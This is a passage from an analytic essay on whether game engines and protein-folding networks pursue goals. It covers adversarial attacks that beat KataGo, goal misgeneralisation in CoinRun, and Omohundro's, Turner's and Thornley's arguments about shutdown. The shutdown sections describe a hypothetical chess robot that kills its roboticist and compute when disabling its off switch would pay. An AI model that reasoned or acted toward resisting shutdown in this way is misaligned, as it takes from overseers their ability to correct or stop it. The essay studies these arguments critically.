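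The bacterial protein RfaH gives more direct evidence of memory. Its tail forms helices when the protein is inactive and flat sheets when it is active. Chakravarty and colleagues used a fast implementation of AlphaFold 2 and found that the first round of computation gave sheets, which later rounds changed into helices. The alignments did not explain the change, since each one gave sheets when the researchers ran it for a single round. When they entered only the tail's sequence, with no alignment or refinement, all 25 predictions were helices, although the isolated tail folds into sheets in the laboratory. The simplest explanation is that the network had stored the helical structure from the whole protein during training and associated it with the tail's sequence. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested the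 same idea with a version of the network trained on fewer structures.

However, a network can retrieve a memory by searching for it. In a Hopfield network, an early type of neural network, each step lowers a mathematical energy until the network settles into a stored pattern. AlphaFold's refinement of RfaH could be a search of this kind that settles into a memorized structure. These tests are better evidence of what AlphaFold's score would measure, if it has one, than of whether it has one.

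### Binding sites that should no longer bind

AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict how a protein and a small molecule, or ligand, fit together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) changed the chemistry of binding sites so that the ligand should leave, and checked whether the predictions changed too. Their main example was the protein CDK2, which binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They altered the eleven amino acids that touch ATP and ran AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the altered protein. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

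| Change to the eleven amino acids | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | ATP in its site |
| All replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | ATP in its site, in much the same position |
| All replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 | ATP still in or near its site, and entirely inside it for two models |
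| Each replaced with a very dissimilar one | 0.00 | ATP still in its site |

The simulations also show ATP bound much of the time after the glycine change, so that result is less damaging than it may look. But the other two changes should have driven ATP out completely. Several of the predicted structures also had overlapping atoms, which any reasonable physical energy function would penalise heavily.

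Masters and colleagues repeated the changes on 285 other complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among its confident predictions, 78% placed the ligand correctly before the changes, and 42% to 52% still did afterwards. The models also responded somewhat to charge. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative end with more and more positive groups, which the site should repel, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the ligand partly out of the site.

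One explanation from Masters and colleagues is that changing a few amino acids hardly affects the database search, so the models receive almost the same alignment. If so, the models mostly match the altered protein to its unaltered relatives. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, a 2026 study, reports that ESMFold's predictions also stay the same when physically they should change. ESMFold predicts structures from a single sequence without an alignment, so the alignment cannot be the whole explanation for its results.

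When AlphaFold 3 still places ATP in a blocked binding site, it resembles the chess program that plays scholar's mate from a list and cannot respond when a pawn blocks the attack. Unlike that program, AlphaFold 3 did respond to many of the changes. But if something in it steers towards physically stable structures, familiar patterns in the input can easily override that steering.

### Inside the folding networks

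In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used activation patching, the method that revealed look-ahead in Leela, to study how folding networks compute a structure. They tested ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They copied activations from a protein with a hairpin (two strands lying side by side) into the network while it processed a region that normally forms helices, and also did the reverse. When they patched all 48 blocks, the region took on the copied shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

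They then patched one block at a time in the successful cases. Copying the information about individual amino acids worked best in the first block and soon stopped working in later ones. Copying the table of pairs only began to work around block 25. The networks seem to compute chemical relationships first and distances later.

The chemistry affects the prediction in roughly the way a biologist would expect. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates positive from negative charge. Pushing the activations for two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, which attract, could turn the helices into a hairpin. Pushing those for both strands of a hairpin towards the same charge moved the strands about 10 ångströms apart. These results are hard to explain if the network only looks up stored structures, but they don't require a search, since a fixed series of calculations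 could use charge in the same way. Lu and colleagues studied only short pieces of protein and switched off the repeated rounds of refinement, where a search might have been easier to see.

The networks also contain information about how accurate their predictions are. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, broke ESMFold's activations down into thousands of simpler features. Features from the first block accounted for 61% of the variation in the model's confidence and 48% of the variation in its true accuracy. Features from the last block accounted for 84% and 60%. As with Leela's forecast of the result, this does not show that the network uses the information to choose anything. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the information would change the predicted structure.

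The best hint of an energy landscape in AlphaFold 2 comes from damaging the network. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) smoothed and shrank the weights in more and more blocks. The predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, unfolded in the order that folding experiments have established. Random noise of the same size produced only broken chains. But ubiquitin is a single protein, and the contacts that lasted longest may just be those the network learned most strongly. With KaiB, a protein that switches folds, the same treatment did not recover the other fold in any of five separately trained versions of the network.

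None of these studies tried on AlphaFold the kind of reversal that would test for a stored goal in Leela. The test would involve finding a quantity that the network lowers as it refines a structure, reversing that quantity's influence, and checking whether the network then returned well-formed but unstable structures.

### Selecting an answer and controlling a world

Even if AlphaFold searches for a low-energy structure, it might not pursue any outcome outside its computation. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski separates two things that people call optimisation in *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019). A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each, and can discard any number of them, because only the final choice matters. A control process acts within a single course of events, where each action affects what it can do next. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile,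 which must correct its path as it flies and cannot go back to try another.

A chess engine both selects and controls. Its search selects among moves on an internal board, where trying a terrible move only uses computing time. The engine then controls a real game by playing the move it selected, and a terrible move there may lose. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory. We can judge the search by whether it finds high-scoring moves in the engine's model of the game, but we judge the engine as a controller by what happens in the game itself.

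AlphaFold refines its prediction of a protein's shape through 48 network blocks and several rounds. This changes its description of the protein but has no effect on the protein, so AlphaFold can get a high formal score for accuracy and zero for goal-directedness towards the protein's actual shape.

Demski was responding to a definition that calls a system an optimiser only if it searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, AlphaFold comes close to meeting that definition. A thermostat changes the temperature of a room without meeting it. So an internal search is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to steer the world. Demski suspected that controllers become "agent-like" at some point before they contain a search, and counted plants as relatively agentic because they achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings.

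AlphaFold doesn't fit selection perfectly either. AlphaFold 2 refines one guess instead of comparing several, and it gets no measure of how accurate any guess is. Demski notes that a search that couldn't evaluate its options would become a control process, because it would have to produce one answer and try to make it good. But a control process such as a missile's guidance also gets feedback on the way to the target, and AlphaFold doesn't. AlphaFold 3 fits selection better because it ranks several structures by confidence, but ordinary code does the ranking after the network has finished.

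### AlphaFold inside a design loop

BindCraft is a program that uses AlphaFold 2 to design proteins that stick to a chosen target, such as a protein involved in a disease. The user supplies the target, a range of lengths for the new protein and, optionally, where it should attach. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes how BindCraft starts with a random sequence and AlphaFold predicts how the resulting protein and the target would fit together. A loss function then gives a lower number for better predicted binding, based largely on AlphaFold's confidence and the contacts between the two proteins.

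BindCraft improves the design with the same calculus that developers use to train a network, but it changes something else. Training adjusts the weights θ, while BindCraft leaves them alone and adjusts the sequence *s*, as *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* explains. In simplified form, with η as the size of a step:

$$\text{training: }\ \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\qquad\qquad \text{design: }\ s\leftarrow s-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}$$

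BindCraft repeats the design step many times. Another network then redesigns the parts of the protein away from the target, and filters reject weak candidates. Depending on the target, 10% to 100% of the designs tested in laboratories bound to it.

The loop reaches good predicted binding from many random starting points, changing the sequence whenever the prediction falls short. This is much closer to Soares's behavioural definition of wanting than a single AlphaFold prediction is. The software, not a chemist, determines each change. In Demski's terms the process is still selection, because nothing outside the computer changes until somebody makes the protein.

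It would be odd to say that AlphaFold acquires a goal when someone puts it in this loop. Its weights stay the same, and it returns the same structure for the same input whether that input comes from BindCraft or a student. The weights supply most of the knowledge used to choose each change, so AlphaFold is arguably more than a passive instrument here, but if a programmer reversed the sign of the loss, the same weights would guide the loop towards proteins that do not bind. The network is also replaceable, since a similar program, BoltzDesign1, uses Boltz-1 for the same purpose, according to *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*.

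AlphaFold's role here is much like that of the evaluation network in Stockfish. The goal belongs to the combination of the loss function, AlphaFold and the code that changes the sequence.

The user wants a protein that binds, but the loop searches for one that AlphaFold predicts will bind. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* warns that this kind of optimisation can produce adversarial sequences, which score well without having the desired property. Roney and Ovchinnikov found a possible sign of this when they used AlphaFold to design sequences for known structures. The designs scored higher than the natural sequences, although on average only 29.1% of their amino acids matched. The scores could still be accurate, since a designed protein may suit a structure better than the natural one does.

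BindCraft's developers guard against false successes by checking the designs with a second version of AlphaFold. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* points out that this version has never been trained on complexes of several proteins, which makes the check partly independent. The check helps, but two related networks can make the same mistake. If a design passes every filter and then fails in the laboratory, the loop has still achieved what its loss function rewards, but the user has not got what they wanted. The user may change the settings and try again, but no step in BindCraft uses the laboratory result.

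## How engines behave when the conditions of play change

We can learn little about an engine's exact goal from its ordinary games, because many goals would lead to the same moves. If "it is trying to win" describes an engine well, we should still be able to use that description to predict its moves when the win is already certain, the opponent is weak or very strange, or someone has changed the rules. This is Rohin Shah's criterion of prediction in new circumstances, and we can now apply it to a fair amount of evidence.

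### Won games that drag on

Leela used to play aimless moves in endgames it had already won, which annoyed people. It would shuffle a piece back and forth or give one away, and then usually win anyway. Its training scores every win as +1, whether mate comes on the next move or fifty moves later. Once the network predicts a result of about 0.99 after any sensible move, the remaining differences are mostly errors in its estimates, so the search does not systematically favor the quick win.

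To address this, the developers added a network output called the moves left head, which they announced in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020). It predicts how many half-moves remain in the game, as Haque (2021) explains in *Road to Perfection*. The search can use this prediction to add a bonus to moves that shorten a winning game or prolong a losing one. By default, the bonus applies only when the expected result is above 0.80 or below −0.80, and its maximum is 0.03, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*.

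Suppose Leela is winning, it predicts that the game will last another 20 half-moves, and each half-move saved is worth 0.002. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out the search's bonus for less-explored moves and some scaling that hardly matters when a win is nearly certain.

| Move | Expected result | Half-moves left afterwards | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the king | 0.992 | 24 | −0.008 | 0.984 |
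| Push a passed pawn | 0.990 | 12 | +0.016 | 1.006 |
| Enter a risky race | 0.930 | 4 | +0.030 | 0.960 |

Without the bonus, Leela shuffles the king because that has the highest expected result, 0.992. Adding the bonus makes it push the pawn instead. The race would save 16 half-moves, which would be worth 0.032, but the bonus is capped at 0.03 and does not make up for the added risk.

The old behaviour supports "it is trying to win" and counts against "it is trying to win quickly" or "it is trying to win material". *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a discussion that a user called 123 started among Leela's followers, makes much the same point. Dietrich Kappe, who had trained special endgame networks for Leela, said its endgame results were good and the games were just ugly. Another user pointed out that ratings depend on points, not material.

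Indifference was probably not the whole explanation, though. One participant reported that Leela had solved 64 of 100 endgame test positions, compared with 97 for Stockfish 11. Others replied that he had used a network more than a year old, but a gap that large suggests that Leela also misjudged some endgames. The two faults can make each other worse, because a fallible player that delays a win has more chances to spoil it. A user complains of this in *Endgame analysis*, a forum thread.

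Leela's preference for speed is now a number in its settings. Users who don't want it can set it to zero. The post *The new MLH settings* recommends a maximum of 0.15, five times the current default. The developers also hoped that using this bonus for speed in training games would teach the network to avoid shuffling on its own.

### Opponents who make mistakes

A plain engine supposes that its opponent will find the best reply. In the three-move example used earlier to explain minimax, move B scored −0.2 against Black's good reply and +6.0 against the blunder, while move C scored +0.7 or +1.1. Against someone who blunders one time in four, B is worth

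$$0.75\times(-0.2)+0.25\times 6.0=1.35$$

on average, which is more than C can give against any reply. Minimax still plays C. *Chess bots do not have goals* lists the failure to bait weak players among its reasons for denying that engines try to win.

In the endgame discussion, Warren D. Smith described a tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen in a drawn position. The position was apparently still a draw afterwards, so the loss of the queen would have made no difference against a perfect opponent. But Smith thought a human opponent might well have lost if Leela had kept it. He called this an "assuming your opponent is perfect" flaw. That seems a better explanation than that Leela lacks a goal, because Leela starts taking chances once someone gives it different information about the opponent.

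Leela's contempt setting is the rating advantage the engine should assume over its opponent. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares it to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the openings that give the best winning chances. The program adjusts the network's win, draw and loss probabilities for the assumed difference in strength before the search uses them. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggests a rating of 2700 and an advantage of 250 for games in which Leela starts without a knight.

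Contempt made it practical for Leela to give such odds to people. Without it, Leela's evaluations would be based on an equally strong opponent, so almost every move would score as a likely loss and the differences between moves would again be small. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) introduced LeelaKnightOdds, a bot that starts without its queen's knight and played more than 1,800 matches in roughly its first three months.

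Searching more can make an engine worse at odds games. As the search goes on, the engine spends a growing share of its time on the opponent's best replies, so the simulated opponent becomes much stronger than the real one. A modified version of Leela avoids this by fixing the mix of replies after a certain number of visits, so that the simulated opponent keeps making mistakes however long the search runs. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, more search had previously stopped helping after about 1,000 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

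Training can also produce this kind of play. Smith proposed games with unequal thinking time, so that the network would play weaker and stronger opponents. Volunteers have since trained networks for odds games. The assumption about the opponent is then spread through the network's weights, so nobody can simply turn it off.

Leela's contempt setting changes the predicted probabilities of a win, draw or loss without changing the value of each result. The draw score setting changes the value of a draw. In Armageddon chess, a tiebreak format, Black wins the match if the game is drawn, so a draw should count as a loss for White.

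| Line | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is 0 | Value if a draw is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20% | 78% | 2% | +0.18 | −0.60 |
| Sharp | 35% | 25% | 40% | −0.05 | −0.30 |

The new draw score makes Leela prefer the sharp line. A high contempt setting could lead to the same choice by raising Leela's estimate of its winning chances there. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude in both cases that Leela had become more eager to win, although only the draw score changed its utility function.

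Both settings change the search but not the policy network. The network still suggests moves suited to ordinary chess against an equal opponent, so the developers advise searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended effect. An early version of the draw score had disappointingly little influence on Leela's choice of openings. So Leela with search does have a goal that people can edit, but editing it doesn't change which moves the policy network suggests.

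### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play and searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

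The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo was behind on points at that stage under the rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another attacker against this protected version of KataGo. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds and captures the ring. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing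 power used to train KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player, and ordinary amateurs beat it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that an amateur can copy the attacker's strategy, though the best-documented case is an expert. This expert, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose.

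KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, which soon made the original attack almost useless. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this defence and two others would hold against new attackers. In one of the others, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer. The table also uses a figure from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the work.

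| Go program | Search visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

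None of the defended programs was safe, though the win rates come from different attackers and so don't rank the defences exactly. The defences made attacks require more computation or succeed less reliably. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, with variations that human players consider subtle and no harder to defend against.

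As of 2026, no published defence appears to have withstood a newly trained attacker. KataGo added support for transformer networks that year, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to the same attack, so the new design gives no strong reason to expect immunity.

### Whether KataGo lacks a goal or a skill

KataGo's forecasts are good evidence that it was trying to win even in the games it lost this way. Wang and colleagues found that it typically gave itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often corrected this forecast only one move before losing the ring. Its search uses these forecasts to choose moves, so it was choosing moves that it rated as winning, but the ratings were badly wrong. The hypothesis that it plays to win but misjudges rings predicts both its ordinary games and these defeats.

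KataGo loses less often when it searches more, which also points to a missing skill. We would expect this if the search is directed at the right result but relies on faulty estimates. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and open in the other. At one layer of the network, a few groups of activations differed sharply between the two. Training on ring positions changed some of the same groups, which suggests a fairly specific error of judgement.

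Nobody has fully explained the error. KataGo's developer proposed that a convolutional network learns a local method for deciding whether a group will survive, and that this method fails on large rings. But the transformer also lost, which is evidence against a cause specific to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only equally strong copies of itself may see few large rings.

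They also found an attack without rings. KataGo gives away two stones when it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network's input marks moves that this rule makes illegal, and losing the stones would not help KataGo even without the rule. This is most likely another misjudgement, but it is less clear what the network gets wrong.

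Soares's purely behavioural definition makes it difficult to distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of desire. KataGo repeatedly fails at an obstacle that a novice could learn to handle, so by that definition it wants to win somewhat less robustly than its record against people would suggest. We can attribute the failure to its judgement only because we can also read its forecasts and know how the search uses them.

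### Changed rules

A programmer can adapt Stockfish to many new rules by editing its move generator or its scores for finished games, but a trained network has to learn them. Even Fischer Random chess (Chess960), which changes only the starting position and castling, can require new training. Oliver Brausch, who wrote a chess engine, claimed in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020) that Leela made pointless moves with its edge pawns when the pieces started on unusual squares. That is one user's anecdote, but according to the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Leela's developers extended the training data to represent the new form of castling and trained a separate network to test it. Leela now plays this variant about as well as Stockfish.

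Go networks also need training for unfamiliar boards. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that learned from several months of games on the 9×9 board and is much stronger there than the main networks. KataGo's developers also provide networks for boards larger than the standard 19×19. KataGomo is a version of KataGo for other board games, and its developer estimates that training it to play almost any of them costs less than 50 dollars.

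A program with search can therefore keep its goal when it loses much of its skill. If someone changes the rules in Leela's code, the search will generate the new legal moves and score finished games correctly, but the network will steer it towards bad moves. The policy network on its own has no goal separate from its skill, so it would go on playing for the old result.

### When the skill survives and the goal does not

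In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that fail in the opposite way from KataGo. They call it "goal misgeneralisation" when an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. To say when such an agent still counts as pursuing a goal, they drew on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices.

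Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it.

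In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking them up always helped. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. The cheese-seeking maze network that Mini and colleagues edited also comes from this research.

These results support Soares's claim that a system can do well at its training target while pursuing something else. They also show that when training leaves a system's goal open, as the objection says of chess engines, new conditions can help narrow it down. A chess engine never receives a flipped board, but the CoinRun agent could be given a level with the coin in a new place, and its behaviour there ruled out getting the coin as its goal. The test could not identify the actual goal, because "reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" would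 both lead the agent past the coin.

Chess engines with search are partly protected from this kind of failure. Their code uses the rules to recognise checkmate, so when the search reaches the end of a game, it does not depend on what the network learned to associate with winning. Until then, it relies on the network's estimates, which could reflect an association that held in training but fails elsewhere. The CoinRun agent had no equivalent code to identify the coin as the target when it chose its actions.

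## Whether a narrow system would resist being switched off

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that, unless its designers took great care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He thought these behaviours would follow from almost any goal without anyone programming them in, and he called them drives because they would appear unless something counteracted them.

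In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on if being off means playing no chess. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a longer version, about a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no more wins, so it has very low utility, and a robot that maximises expected utility will look for a way to prevent it. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because a utility function that counts only chess games has no penalty for murder. The robot would also resist any attempt to make it play checkers as well as chess, since that would mean less chess.

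The reasoning is sound for the robot Omohundro describes, but it's much less clear that any real chess program resembles that robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, limits the claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems and defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world. Stockfish is powerful at chess, but it's unclear whether it takes actions in the world in Omohundro's sense.

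### What the argument needs

The argument depends on four conditions, which Omohundro's robot meets by construction:

1. Shutdown is represented: the system's model of its situation includes the possibility of being off.
2. Shutdown is costly: being off lowers the score the system expects.
3. Prevention is possible: at least one of the system's available outputs would make shutdown less likely.
4. Prevention is considered: whatever selects the system's outputs takes that effect into account.

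| Condition | Omohundro's robot | Stockfish | Leela with search | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is represented | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown is costly | Yes | No: an interrupted search has no score | No | No |
| Prevention is possible | Yes | Not by any chess move, in normal use | Not by any chess move, in normal use | No |
| Prevention is considered | Yes | No | No | No |

A chess interface can send Stockfish a command to stop, which the engine checks for regularly during its search. When the command arrives, Stockfish ends the search and returns the best move found so far. Another command makes it quit. The search tree contains only chess positions, so it includes neither event, and no line of play gets a better score for avoiding them. Leela handles these commands in much the same way.

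Stockfish does guard against one kind of interruption. It loses the game if its clock runs out, so a separate piece of code divides the remaining time among the moves to come and ends each search early enough. Programmers compared running out of time with staying within it, and wrote this rule. The search itself never makes that comparison, although the result looks a little like self-preservation.

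A user who stops AlphaFold halfway through a prediction gets no structure. Nothing in the computation represents being stopped as worse than finishing, and no structure AlphaFold could return would make the user less likely to stop it.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that shutdown is a loss for a system with a settled goal that takes time to achieve, but that the loss gives the system an incentive to act only if some worthwhile action would prevent it. Otherwise the system has what Clark calls a "regret". A chess engine that somehow came to represent its own shutdown, but could still output only chess moves, would be in that position. Real chess engines do not represent their own shutdown.

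### A goal defined inside the game

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that Omohundro's chess example is impossible by definition. Programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, and the goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would let the program search further among chess positions, but not step outside them. The post rejects the reply that the search space could be made larger as begging the question. It argues that someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

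The post is right about Stockfish, and its point about computing power is important. A search through chess positions at depth 100 contains no more information about power cables than one at depth 10. But in its drone example, the post concedes much of Omohundro's argument. He was writing about a robot that models the world and acts in it, and the post agrees that such a machine might do terrible things for the sake of chess. The disagreement is mostly about whether "a chess program" should mean that robot or Stockfish. A standard AI textbook, which Clark quotes, also describes a machine like the robot, one that blackmails its chess opponent and hijacks extra computing power. The textbook calls this a logical consequence of making winning the machine's only objective. That doesn't follow for Stockfish, because the argument also requires a machine that models the world and acts in it.

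### When disabling the switch would pay

Suppose that a chess robot does meet all four conditions. If it plays on, it wins with probability 0.90, unless someone switches it off first, which happens with probability *q*. It can instead spend some of its time disabling the switch. That removes the risk, but its chance of winning falls to 0.88. If a shutdown counts as a loss, disabling the switch is better when

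$$0.90\,(1-q)<0.88,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{0.02}{0.90}\approx 2.2\%$$

So even a small risk of shutdown would be enough. But this depends on how the robot scores an interrupted game.

| How the robot scores a shutdown | Disabling the switch pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| As a loss | 2.2% |
| As a draw, worth half a win | 5% |
| The game does not count, and only finished games matter | It never pays |
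| As a loss, along with 1,000 later games it would have had a 90% chance of winning | 0.002% |

If interrupted games do not count, the robot compares 0.90 with 0.88 whatever the value of *q*, and leaves the switch alone. The last row is closest to Omohundro's robot, whose goal is to win as many games as possible over its whole future. That robot would accept a two-percentage-point lower chance of winning the current game to avoid a chance of about one in 45,000 of missing all later games. His example therefore depends largely on a utility function that adds up wins across games. AlphaZero's training objective scores each game separately, and Stockfish's search evaluates only the current game.

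A robot whose goal is to win could even do better by being switched off. If it has only a 10% chance of winning and an interrupted game counts as a draw, shutdown raises its expected score from 0.10 to 0.50. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work, an optimal agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. This agent switches itself off as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. MIRI's claim that shutdown is an obstacle to any goal is therefore too strong without an assumption about how the goal scores being off.

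Stockfish cannot make this calculation, because its model contains neither *q* nor the action of disabling a switch. Researchers who study shutdown formally have to add such elements to their models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents every act as a pair, one part of which specifies whether the system shuts down. *Human Control* (2023) defines a shutdown problem as a causal chain: the AI makes a decision, a person responds, the AI decides whether to obey, it shuts down or stays on, and this affects the resulting utility. In a chess engine's model, the only other party is the opponent, who replies with chess moves.

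### What the theorem about optimal policies proves

Omohundro argued from one goal at a time, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a result about goals in general in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent takes actions to move between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is one that earns as much reward as possible. They represented shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

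In a small example, an agent can either enter the off state and remain there or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. The agent is scored on its average reward over an unlimited time, so only the place where it ends up matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy stays on. With 99 rooms, being off would be best in only 1% of the arrangements.

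Turner and colleagues' theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated environments. To define "most", they take any reward function and consider all the reward functions that result from reassigning its rewards to different states. They show that avoiding a given terminal state is optimal for at least half of these, and for more than half if the agent has enough other places to settle. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, going left means that a ghost catches the player at once. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, because staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach. These reward functions need not resemble the game's actual scoring.

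The theorem applies to shutdown only if shutdown is one of the states in the model. We could model chess as a decision process of this kind, with positions as states and the opponent as part of the environment, but the terminal states would then be finished games. Stockfish doesn't avoid those in general. It tries to reach the ones in which it has checkmated its opponent and to avoid the ones in which it has been checkmated. Even in the Pac-Man example, "death" happens to a character on the screen, and a program that keeps the character alive is not protecting its own process.

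Two other features of the theorem limit how far it applies to real systems. It concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It also counts reward functions without accounting for how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so a system's reward function is not a random draw.

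The philosopher David Thorstad presses this last point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He observes that an agent maximises its own values, so we learn little about what it will do from the fact that it would avoid shutdown if we shuffled those values. He also offers a counterexample called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but then the number of states in a model should not matter so much for shutdown either.

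Dreamland shows how much the theorem's conclusion depends on how someone divides the world into states, but it does not refute the mathematics. Similarly, a modeller could add an off state to a diagram of Stockfish and derive a tendency to avoid it, even though Stockfish's search contains no such state.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make the theorem more applicable to trained systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains that they assume an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have performed optimally in training. In a new situation where the agent could shut down or carry on, most of those reward functions favour carrying on. The earlier table shows a similar case, with three utility functions that agree about every finished chess game but disagree about flipped boards. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because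 training on some situations affects what a system does in similar ones. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. The dispute doesn't apply to Leela's policy network, because nothing in its input could indicate that it might be switched off.

### Preferences about being on

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what an agent would have to be like to leave its shutdown button alone. In his setting, which Thorstad describes, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent has preferences that are consistent in several standard ways, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. He proves that such an agent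 will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

If an interrupted game counts as a draw, the chess robot's behavior depends on its chance of winning. With a 90% chance of winning, it prevents the shutdown if the risk of one is high enough to justify interfering, but with a 10% chance of winning, it causes a shutdown. It would be certain to leave the switch alone only if it had no preference between being shut down and playing on. Thornley's setting does not include any loss from interfering, so his result has no threshold like the 2.2% above.

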